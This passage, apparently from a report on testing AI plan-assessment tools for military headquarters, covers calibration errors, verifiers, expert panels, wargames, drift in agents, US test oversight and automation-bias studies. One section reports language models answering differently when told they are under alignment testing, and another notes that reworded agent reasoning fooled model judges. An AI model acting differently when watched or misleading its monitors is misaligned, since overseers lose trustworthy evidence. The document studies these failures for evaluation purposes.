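A small calibration error, even over a long record, can mislead because it is an average and may hide larger errors at the scores where a commander's decision could change. In the example, a commander who accepts only plans scored at least 80% is affected by the 20-point gap at 90%, not the average gap of 14 points. A tool that scores a tenth of its plans 20 points too high and the rest exactly right has a calibration error of only 0.02, but all the errors may be just above the acceptance threshold. Evaluators can find this problem by reporting the gap separately for scores near the threshold.

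Pooling different types of plan can also make discrimination look better than it is. Suppose a tool gives every road march a 90% chance of success and every river crossing 40%, and those are the true success rates. With 100 plans of each type, a random success outranks a random failure 77% of the time, counting ties as half, and the tool's Brier score is 27% better than if it had given every plan the overall success rate of 65%. But the tool can't distinguish a good river crossing from a bad one, so the apparent skill disappears when evaluators score each type separately. Weather researchers in the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warn that pooling different conditions can hide changes in performance and exaggerate skill. Hathidara found something similar in the pooled results for two of three text-based environments, where a predictor that used only the step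 number and the length of the model's output matched or beat the trained model's confidence.

Easy test cases can similarly lower the measured calibration error. If a supplier adds 800 simple marches to the 200 exercise plans, scores them all at 95%, and 95% of them work, the error falls from 0.14 to 0.028 although the tool is no better at the original plans. A test success rate much higher than the headquarters normally sees is a sign of this problem. Evaluators can sort the test plans by difficulty, judged before the results are known, and check whether the gap between estimated and actual success rates widens as the plans get harder. Suvarna and colleagues found that the gap was slightly wider, by 2 to 3 points, on their harder set of computer tasks than on their easier set, because the models' estimates fell by less than their success rates.

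Plans that a commander rejects have no outcome, and this can make a tool look worse or better than it is. If the staff had carried out only the plans scored 70% or more, the record would contain 160 plans with success rates of 70% and 60%. Resolution would fall from 0.0175 to about 0.002. The tool would seem almost unable to tell stronger plans from weaker ones, because the plans it rated lowest would be missing.

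Suppose an AI tool gives each of 100 plans a 90% chance of success, but 30 of them would fail. The commander looks closely at the plans and rejects 25 of those 30. Of the 75 plans carried out, 70 work, a success rate of 93%. The tool appears well calibrated because the commander removed most of the bad plans. If a later commander trusted that record and approved every plan scored 90%, three in ten would fail. Evaluators can tell that plans are missing from the record by comparing the number scored at each level with the number carried out. In exercises, the staff can also run a random sample of the rejected plans to see how many would have worked.

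Changing plans after they are scored distorts the calibration record, because staff are often reacting to the score. Suppose officers see 40 plans scored 40%, add engineers and fuel, and 28 of them then work. The tool would appear underconfident by 30 points, and a correction based on that record would turn 40% into 70%, even for weak plans that nobody had strengthened. Mandel and Barnes point out that intelligence analysts are easier to judge than doctors in this respect, because analysts do not intervene in the events they forecast, whereas a doctor's treatment can change the outcome. A large difference in success rates between changed and unchanged plans with the same score suggests that the changes have distorted the record. Staff should score a plan again after each important change and compare the outcome with the last score before the plan began. Deleting every changed plan would create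 another gap in the record.

A good record may also stop applying when the setting changes. *Development and Validation of the Chronic Disease Population Risk Tool (CDPoRT)* built a model of disease risk in Ontario and tested it in Manitoba. For women, the gap between average predicted and actual risk grew from almost nothing in Ontario to about 3 percentage points in Manitoba. For men, it was about 1 point. Both gaps are small, but the model only moved from one Canadian province to another. The calibration of a tool tested on desert exercises may worsen much more when a headquarters uses it for river crossings against a different enemy.

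Updating a model can change its scores too. Suvarna and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and Tmax-9B, a version of it with further training. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 points and Tmax-9B by 22. A staff that kept subtracting 38 points after switching to Tmax-9B would have made its estimates 16 points too low. Since suppliers can update a model without changing its name, staff should log the exact version and investigate any unexplained shift in the average score.

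The clearest sign of an outdated record is that corrected scores stop matching recent results. If plans with a corrected score of 70% still work 70% of the time, there is only about a 2% chance that 15 or fewer of the next 30 will succeed. But 30 plans are often too few to reveal a smaller decline, from 70% to 60%. After a move or an update, the staff should therefore start a new record and keep it separate from the old one until the results in both agree.

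## Checking an assessment when no outcome will be known

Headquarters write many more war plans than they carry out, so most feasibility scores can never be compared with a real outcome. Exercises can provide an outcome for a battalion's attack, but not for a campaign involving whole fleets and air forces. Evaluators can still compare the score with a proxy outcome, such as a simulation run or an expert panel's verdict. They can also check for properties that any sound assessment must have, such as fuel figures that add up, but these checks can only show that a score is wrong. Only a proxy outcome gives evaluators a success rate to compare with the tool's 85%.

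### Checking the arithmetic

Fuel, range, timing, ammunition and transport are mostly arithmetic, and ordinary software calculates them the same way every time. Suppose the battalion starts crossing a bridge at 17:00 and the town is an hour's drive beyond it. The bridge can carry only one vehicle at a time and each crossing takes five minutes, so at most 24 vehicles can be across by 19:00 and in the town by 20:00. If a tool gives an 85% chance that at least 30 will be there by then, it is wrong whatever the enemy does. Such checks can only rule plans out, because they take no account of the enemy.

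CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied two planning tasks with a large computable part: resupplying Army artillery with ammunition, and planning each day's air sorties. Access to data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the data exists only at individual units, often in slides or spreadsheets each unit designs for itself. Software that uses last week's ammunition count will produce a precise but wrong answer, so the reviewer needs to see the date and source of each input.

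Researchers have also paired language models with plan verifiers, programs that step through a plan and check that each action is possible at that point and that the final state meets the goal. A verifier would reject a plan that sends a truck out of a depot it has not yet reached. In the LLM-Modulo design, which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published in 2024, the language model proposes a plan and outside checkers list the plan's faults. The model then tries again until every checker passes the plan or the attempts run out.

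The checker needs to be separate from the model. In a 2023 test by Karthik Valmeekam, Matthew Marquez and Kambhampati, GPT-4 solved 88 of 100 block-stacking puzzles with a conventional verifier, but only 55 when it checked its own plans. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans as valid. Newer models probably do much better on such puzzles, but a conventional verifier's approval still means specifically that the plan satisfies the written rules.

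Someone has to write those rules. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) describe a related design in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, in which engineers write rules for what an AI agent may do, verify them before deployment, and then check each proposed action against them. They warn that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than a property that software can prove. For example, a verifier can enforce "no vehicle over 40 tonnes on the bridge" but not "relieve the town without excessive losses".

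A plan can also pass a separate check on each part even when the parts conflict. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, one agent plans supply, another plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection. Each plan is valid alone, but the three assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. A staff can catch some of these conflicts by using one table of units, routes and times for every calculation.

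### What a panel of experts can settle

Experts can judge the parts of a plan that no formula covers. Several officers independently read each plan, without seeing the tool's score, and decide whether it could work. Evaluators then use the share of plans that the officers call viable in place of a success rate.

The officers' disagreements limit what this comparison can show. Suppose two officers judge 100 plans, each calls 80 of them viable, and they give the same verdict on 80. Two people who called 80% of plans viable at random would agree on about 68 (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two graders achieved, which here is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The planners who graded the MA-Bench briefs did only slightly better.

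If every plan is either viable or not, and the two officers make independent mistakes at the same rate, then officers who agree on 80% of plans are each right about 89% of the time. A tool that was right about every plan would therefore match one officer's verdicts only about 89% of the time. It would match the majority verdict of three such officers about 96% of the time. Evaluators cannot use a panel to detect differences between tools that are smaller than the panel's error rate.

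Adding officers helps less when they make the same mistakes. Graduates of the same staff college may all overlook the same danger, and their agreement will then hide it. A panel with an engineer, a logistics officer and someone who argues the enemy's side is more likely to notice the danger.

Using a language model as the judge is cheaper but introduces its own errors. Richard and colleagues cite a benchmark in which no model judge performed well on all types of task. In other work they review, verdicts changed when researchers reworded the grading instructions without changing their meaning. Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, while leaving its actions the same, raised the rate of false approvals by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider model judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

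### Simulations and wargames

A simulation can play out thousands of plans, including ones that a commander would reject, and evaluators can calculate Brier scores from the results as they would after an exercise. But the tool may become calibrated to the simulator and not to war. Suppose plans rated 80% succeed in 80% of simulated runs, but the simulator leaves out radio jamming, which would defeat a quarter of those successful plans in a war. The real success rate would then be 60%. Another 10,000 runs would narrow the margin of error around 80% but wouldn't move the estimate towards 60%.

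The problem is worst when the tool was trained on the same simulator or uses it to produce ratings, because any mistake in the simulator then affects both the rating and the simulated outcome used to check it. Evaluators should use a different simulator and vary the uncertain settings, such as how many losses the defenders accept before withdrawing. If the success rate ranges from 45% to 85% across reasonable settings, the staff should report that range rather than its midpoint.

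Simulations can also show what kinds of plan a tool tends to propose. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three language models choosing the actions. All three chose some civilian targets, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Drinkall does not claim to measure the models against correct answers, and newer models have replaced all three. A headquarters could still use this kind of test to check whether a tool proposes plans its commander could not accept.

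Wargames add human opponents, who adapt in ways that a programmed enemy may not. But they take days of officers' time, so few staffs can play a plan often enough to estimate a success rate. The people running the game can also change its result. In a Japanese wargame before the Battle of Midway in 1942, an umpire ruled that American bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two aircraft carriers. According to the naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida, the presiding admiral, Matome Ugaki, reduced the hits to three, leaving only one carrier sunk. Japan lost both carriers in the battle, along with two others.

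Wargames are more useful for finding ways a plan could fail than for checking whether a percentage estimate is accurate. If the battalion loses three games because the enemy mines the far bank, the staff has good reason to change the plan, but it has learned little about how likely a real enemy is to lay those mines.

### Comparisons with past operations

Staff can check a tool's scores against past operations, whose outcomes are known. For river crossings, they can collect past crossings against a defended bank and count the successes. If 7 of 12 succeeded, the observed success rate is 58%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 81%. An average score of 75% for ordinary crossings would be consistent with that record, but an average of 95% would be too high.

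The result depends on which operations the staff treats as comparable. Counting only crossings under smoke might give 4 successes in 5 attempts, while counting every attack across an obstacle might give 45 in 100. The narrow group resembles the plan more closely but is too small to be reliable. The staff should choose its criteria before looking at the results, then report how much the success rate changes under other reasonable criteria. The record also leaves out crossings that commanders thought too dangerous to attempt, so it may make a reckless plan look better than it is.

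Evaluators could instead ask the tool to rate old plans whose results they know. But a language model may have been trained on accounts of how those operations ended. If it gives the 1961 plan for a landing near Trinidad, Cuba, a low score, it may simply have recognised the run-up to the Bay of Pigs. Changing the names and places helps, but the model may still recognise the events. To check for this, evaluators can ask it afterwards which operation the plan describes, and compare its accuracy on famous and obscure cases. Unpublished records are safer to test with because the model is less likely to have been trained on them.

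### Planted flaws

Engineers have long tested systems by deliberately introducing faults to see whether the systems detect them. A staff can test an assessment tool the same way by copying sound plans and adding a single flaw to each copy, such as a fuel convoy that arrives after the tanks have run dry. Comparing the tool's assessments of the original and the copy shows whether it identifies the flaw and how far its score falls. If removing half the fuel a plan needs lowers the score only from 85% to 80%, the tool is hardly taking fuel into account.

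The test has to include the sound plans, because a tool that flags every plan will catch all the flawed ones. Suppose a tool flags 40 of 50 flawed plans and 15 of 50 sound ones, and that one in ten real plans has a flaw of this kind. Out of 100 real plans, it will flag 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of its 35 flags (23%) will be right, but just 2 of the 65 plans it passes will be flawed. This tool would be useful for choosing which plans deserve a closer look, but its flags would be a poor reason to reject a plan.

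A detection rate applies only to the kinds of flaw that evaluators planted. Richard and colleagues suggest generating faults from a published list of 14 ways in which groups of AI agents fail, or replaying failures from earlier trials. For planning tools, evaluators should also plant omissions, the most common kind of failure in MA-Bench. For example, they could delete the engineers' report on the bridge and check whether the tool flags the bridge's load limit as unknown. They should report a separate detection rate for each type of flaw, because a tool that finds nearly every arithmetic error but few missing hazards can still have a good average rate.

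### Repeated runs and reworded inputs

If a tool's score for the same plan varies between runs, that can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose a tool's scores for any one plan have a standard deviation of 8 points, and its long-run average is 5 points higher for the bridge attack than for the ford. If the staff runs the tool once on each plan, the ford will score higher about a third of the time. Averaging 20 runs for each plan reduces that to about 2%.

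Evaluators need to keep the model version, settings, available tools and starting memory the same across these runs. Richard and colleagues expect agents to vary more than a model that gives a single answer, because each step builds on the previous one, so an early difference can change everything after it. They cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which reported effects smaller than the noise between runs.

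Evaluators can also change details that should not matter, such as the order of the documents or the names of the units, and see whether the score changes. Other tests check whether the tool's answers follow the rules of probability. The chances it gives for a plan's success and failure should add up to 100%. The chance it gives of relieving the town by the sixth day should be at least as high as the chance it gives for any earlier deadline. If a tool breaks these rules, at least one of its answers is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Passing all these tests does not prove that the tool is accurate.

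### Agents that change after testing

A test result is useful only if it still applies to the tool the staff is using. This is harder to ensure with agents that choose their own sources, remember earlier work and delegate tasks to other agents. Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO organisations, and identified eight assumptions behind those practices that are less reliable for agents.

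| What testers assume | How a planning agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can define the range of behaviour and sample it | Two similar-looking orders, such as moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack, carry very different risks |
| They know the inputs in advance | The agent decides which sources to consult |
| The connected systems stay the same | An ally connects its own system after the test |
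| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Small early differences grow, and memory carries over between trials |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory alters its behaviour while the software version stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Parts that work alone will work together | Supply and strike agents assume different timetables |
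| A person can supervise the system and intervene | The agent makes recommendations faster than officers can examine them |

Engineers often justify relying on a system with an assurance case, which consists of claims about the system, evidence, and an argument connecting the two. Richard and colleagues see the argument as the weak link, because accurate test results may not apply to an agent in the field. They conclude that publicly documented methods cannot support broad claims about how a whole system will behave, but that narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. They propose ten:

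- Three concern what the system may do. It has a defined role and context, testers can recognise an invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable, and software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect.
- Three concern change. Testers can distinguish a real change in behaviour from noise, find its cause, and make an authorised correction reach everything that depends on it in time for the mission.
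- Four concern groups of agents. Testers can re-establish confidence in the whole group, observe what its members pass to each other, trace failures to their origin, and detect abilities or goals that emerge only in the group.

A claim about a planning tool might be that a named version, using listed data sources, finds at least 80% of the supply flaws planted in plans for battalion attacks lasting less than two days. An officer can test that claim and see that it does not cover a naval blockade.

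Richard and colleagues also recommend that evidence have expiry conditions and that someone be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A calendar date alone is not enough, because an agent with memory can change within a week. The staff could decide that its evidence expires after six months, or earlier if the supplier changes the model, a new data source or agent joins, or the tool's behaviour moves outside its normal range. The staff could detect such a shift by keeping a frozen copy of the tool as tested and giving the same sample of live inputs to the copy and the version in use. If their answers grow further apart, the staff needs to test the tool again.

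Richard and colleagues interviewed about a dozen experts but did not test any systems. Many of the remedies they discuss have not been tried in military command. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The researchers' ten claims also cover little of the question of human supervision, which can't be answered without experiments with people.

### Models that recognise a test

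Signs that a model is being tested may also change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Five factors were either high or low: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times in each of two versions, which were identical except that one began with a sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values.

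That sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 26.8 to almost zero. The sentence also reduced the number of models most affected by the probability of success from 17 of 20 to eight. The other 12 were most affected by civilian victims. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The relative weight they gave to civilian victims did not clearly increase overall.

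The 13-point fall can't be applied to feasibility scores because the models were deciding whether to fight, not estimating the chance of success, and the added sentence was unusually direct. Chupilkin also could not separate the effects of the word "tested" and the phrase "human values". But earlier research that Chupilkin cites found that models can sometimes recognise an evaluation from the prompt. A military exercise set in an invented country could also hint to a model that it is being evaluated.

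If a tool's feasibility scores change when it is being tested, its calibration record from tests will be misleading. Suppose a tool gives a set of plans an average score of 70% in a labelled test, and 70% of them work, so it appears well calibrated. If it gives the same plans an average of 80% in daily use, it is overconfident by 10 points. A larger test of the same kind would not reveal this, and a correction fitted to the test scores would not remove it. If the tool also weighs the facts differently during a test, it may rank the plans in a different order, which no fixed correction can repair. Tests with planted flaws can mislead in a similar way, because a model that detects the test may search harder for mistakes than it does in daily use.

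Chupilkin recommends that auditors compare versions of a test that differ in how obvious their purpose is. A staff can do this by randomly labeling some plans as tests and checking whether their scores differ from the others. It can also record the tool's scores during everyday planning. Finally, it can mix plans with planted flaws in with the real ones, as long as an officer keeps a list of the false plans so that nobody acts on them.

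### Who tests these tools

In the United States, developers and programme offices carry out the early tests. Each armed service's operational test organisation, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, then tests systems in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983, oversees testing of the major programmes. The director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress, which gives the office some independence from the services that buy the systems.

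The office's rules for AI do not yet cover language models. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent set of test cases that does not overlap with the training data and that developers never see. The rule would make sense for planning tools too, but the manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its wider policies for testing weapon systems by the end of the year, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency.

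The office also has far fewer people than it had in early 2025. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff to 30. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" as the reason. The authorised civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) total 89 before the cut, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. A critical letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), gives the starting figure as 126.

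The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, but staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. The letter also quotes the auditors' finding that the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier". A planning tool that the Pentagon buys as a rapid prototype may therefore reach a headquarters without the office reviewing it.

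The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is responsible for AI across the department, and both promotes its adoption and oversees its responsible use. These duties can conflict when a test goes badly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from October 2026, counts 378 reported uses of AI in the department. The division responsible for building trust in AI through testing and monitoring had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that GAO's auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment.

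AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) summarises a law in which Congress ordered more testing. The law sets up an assessment team under the same AI officer. The team must assess major AI systems by 2028 and close by 2030.

Less is publicly known about how many testers allied forces have and how independent they are. In Britain, a 2024 defence rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936, makes the organisations that develop and use AI responsible for showing that it is dependable. NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022 to work on a certification standard, but member countries remain responsible for testing their own systems. If one country connects its planning agent to a coalition's system for a joint operation, earlier tests do not cover the combined system, and no national tester has authority over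 all of it.

A headquarters may therefore have to do much of the testing itself. CSET recommends that the Pentagon's AI office fund data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands. Because these teams would work alongside the planners who use the tools, they would need to report to someone other than the officer who chose the tools.

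## How reviewers respond to a machine's advice

A tool's test record covers only its ratings, but whether a bad plan goes ahead also depends on the officer who checks those ratings. Researchers do not seem to have measured how often officers accept wrong feasibility ratings of military plans or dismiss right ones. They have, however, run experiments on people identifying aircraft, approving strikes, solving puzzles, diagnosing patients and deciding on bail with advice from a machine.

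### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice pictures with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten more, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden.

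After each answer, an adviser usually recommended "friendly" or "enemy", and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser had completed extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. In about a ninth of the trials, participants received no advice and could not revise their answers.

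The researchers measured automation bias on the five easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice by looking. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Those percentages appear to count every easier trial with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. In trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets were therefore about half as likely as civilians to switch to the AI's wrong answer, although the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors.

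Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. But this figure could greatly overstate aversion, because it seems to count keeping a right answer as rejecting the AI's advice. It is again a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of them, so participants "rejected" right advice about nine times in ten. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly without help, so in most trials with right advice, the AI was probably agreeing with an answer they had already given. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it and not because they distrust the adviser.

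The cadets responded more to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested than to whether it was an AI or a human. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had gone through extensive testing and 4.6% when it had not, while AI and human advisers had almost the same influence. Neither the testing nor the type of adviser mattered much to the civilians. The paper's summary statistics give overall switching rates about twice as high as this comparison does, so the difference between the two rates is more reliable than the rates themselves.

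Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' greater reliance on the "extensively tested" adviser as well-placed trust. But they varied the accuracy of the advice separately from the description of its testing, so that adviser should have been wrong about as often as the other one. Officers could likewise rely more on a planning tool because its supplier says it has passed thorough tests, even if none of those tests involved a river crossing.

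It is also unclear whether training explains the cadets' advantage. They knew more about AI than the civilians, but AI background made no significant difference in the statistical model to how often people followed wrong advice. The cadets were much better at the practice task, where civilians scored 52%, barely above guessing. The model adjusts for practice scores, but such a large gap is hard to adjust for fully. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many more people had used chatbots. The cadets were also volunteers (236 of the 529 invited) and had little of the experience of an officer who reviews plans for a division.

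The experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses a danger because the machine does not flag it. It also differed from planning in two ways that probably made wrong advice easier to resist. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a staff officer often sees the rating first. Participants could also find the evidence they needed in the picture, but an officer who doubts that a battalion has enough fuel may need an hour and three telephone calls to find out.

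### Other military samples

The 702 civilians came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), for which Horowitz and Kahn ran the same experiment with 9,000 adults. They found that people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to algorithms. People with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

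If the same is true of officers, a short introductory course could make some of them more likely to follow bad ratings. But the evidence about very knowledgeable people is thin. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross, studied a situation closer to a real military decision. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of an AI system that armed forces use in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect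 of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) adds that more detailed information removed the difference, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

This is the best evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. It does not show that they judged the AI correctly, which depends on whether the strikes they rejected were sound. The experiments also concerned decisions to use force, whereas a feasibility tool sometimes advises against acting. Officers who are slow to approve a strike on a machine's advice may be just as slow to cancel an attack when the tool advises against it. They may also be less cautious about a rating of fuel supplies than about advice that could lead to civilian deaths.

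Surveys of trust are a weaker guide, because people can distrust a tool and still use it. Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) uses a conjoint experiment with members of the US military, in which participants judge imaginary systems that differ in several features at once, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects trust. Kahn and colleagues summarise Lushenko's work, including a study of cadets he conducted with Robert Sparrow, as showing that military participants trust AI in theory but are conservative about how to use and oversee it. This attitude is encouraging, but it does not show what an officer would do with a green rating and no time to check it.

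Officers may also ignore a tool. The Australian Army Research Centre put people in realistic simulations where they had to decide whether to use lethal force, and found that they may not always take an AI tool's information into account. A headquarters could therefore have a well-calibrated tool that makes no difference to its decisions.

### Following a wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested people on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Without telling participants, the researchers made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting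 wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident, at 77% on average compared with 65%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who received more wrong answers. A commander who asks the reviewing officer how sure they are may therefore get a higher figure because the officer used the tool, even if the plan is no better.

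These puzzles probably exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the chatbot's wrong answer matched many people's first instinct. In planning, the nearest equivalent is a favourable rating for a plan the staff already likes. Reviewers would find it easier to overrule a tool that made an absurd mistake, such as routing tanks across a lake.

A second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Without the chatbot, their accuracy was 33%, compared with 47% for people with unlimited time. Both groups followed about the same share of the chatbot's wrong answers, 72% with the time limit and 75% without it. The time limit seems to have worsened people's own reasoning without making them less selective about the chatbot's advice. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who used it at least twice answered correctly only 20% of the time without a time limit and 12% with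 one.

In a third experiment, participants were paid for accuracy and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), they became much more likely to override the AI's wrong answers. But those answers still lowered their accuracy, and a military staff rarely gets feedback that fast.

AI advice may also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers made the AI wrong almost every time, so the study doesn't establish how large the effect would be with a good tool. But a reviewer's most useful advice to a commander is often "we don't know whether the bridge can carry the tanks", and an officer may be less willing to write that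 when the AI has given a precise figure such as 85%.

### Doctors and judges with risk scores

Some doctors and judges receive a number much like a feasibility score. It estimates an uncertain fact about a single case, and they have to combine it with what they know before deciding.

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. An AI model scored how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without the model, clinicians were right 73% of the time. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but a deliberately biased model (for example, one that rated pneumonia as likely in every patient over 80) lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding pictures that showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the score did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

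The biased scores hurt reviewers about four times as much as the good scores helped them. If the same held for military plans, a tool that gave biased scores on more than about one plan in five would leave reviewers worse off than no tool. The ratio depends on how far off the biased scores are and how good the reviewers already are, so a headquarters would have to measure its own ratio.

Experience helps reviewers resist a machine's wrong advice, but even experienced reviewers are often misled. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all experience levels graded about 80% of the X-rays correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. All were specialists and could see the X-rays themselves. A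 logistics officer reviewing the logistics part of a plan would be in a similar position to the experienced radiologists, but would be more like the least experienced ones when reviewing the electronic warfare part.

Doctors can also give too little weight to a good score. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that an AI's probabilities were more accurate than those of most radiologists in their experiment, yet showing the radiologists these probabilities did not improve their average performance. The radiologists tended to underweight the AI's estimate and to treat it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. A reviewer makes the second mistake by counting a tool's rating as independent confirmation of a staff estimate when both relied on the same scout's report about the bridge.

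Judges have often disregarded risk scores. From 2011, Kentucky required its courts to use them for defendants awaiting trial, with release as the default for those at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson (2018) found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly varied whether a judge saw the score, and found that seeing it had little effect on the decisions.

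Algorithm aversion does not explain all of this. The scores estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime, and a judge may care about other things, just as a commander may rightly reject a feasible plan because it would lose too many lives. A judge who overrules a favourable score and keeps a defendant in jail also never learns whether the defendant would have behaved well, and so gets no sign of having been wrong. Headquarters have the same problem when they reject a plan.

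### Why reviewers stop checking

More reliable tools can increase automation bias. In a 2016 review of earlier experiments, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Checking a consistently accurate tool takes effort and almost never uncovers a mistake. If a tool misjudges one plan in 50, an officer who carefully checks 20 of its ratings has about a two-thirds chance of finding no mistakes. With a tool that misjudges three plans in ten, the officer is almost certain to find a mistake and will probably keep checking.

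A more accurate tool can save the staff time without making the commander safer if reviewers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If a tool misjudges 20 plans in 100 and reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes, eight get through. If a better version misjudges only ten but reviewers catch just 20% of the mistakes, eight still get through.

Advice that is hard to check has a similar effect. Lyell and Coiera link automation bias to verification complexity, the mental effort needed to check the machine's recommendation. When checking is slow, people are more likely to judge the advice by how it sounds or by their general opinion of the tool. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the features that make these systems useful, such as reducing mental load, also encourage people to hand over too much judgment.

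*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to advice when they cannot find out whether it was right. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with the rest. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much influence the chatbot had by then.

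| Chatbot's record | Persuaded people, with feedback | Persuaded people, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

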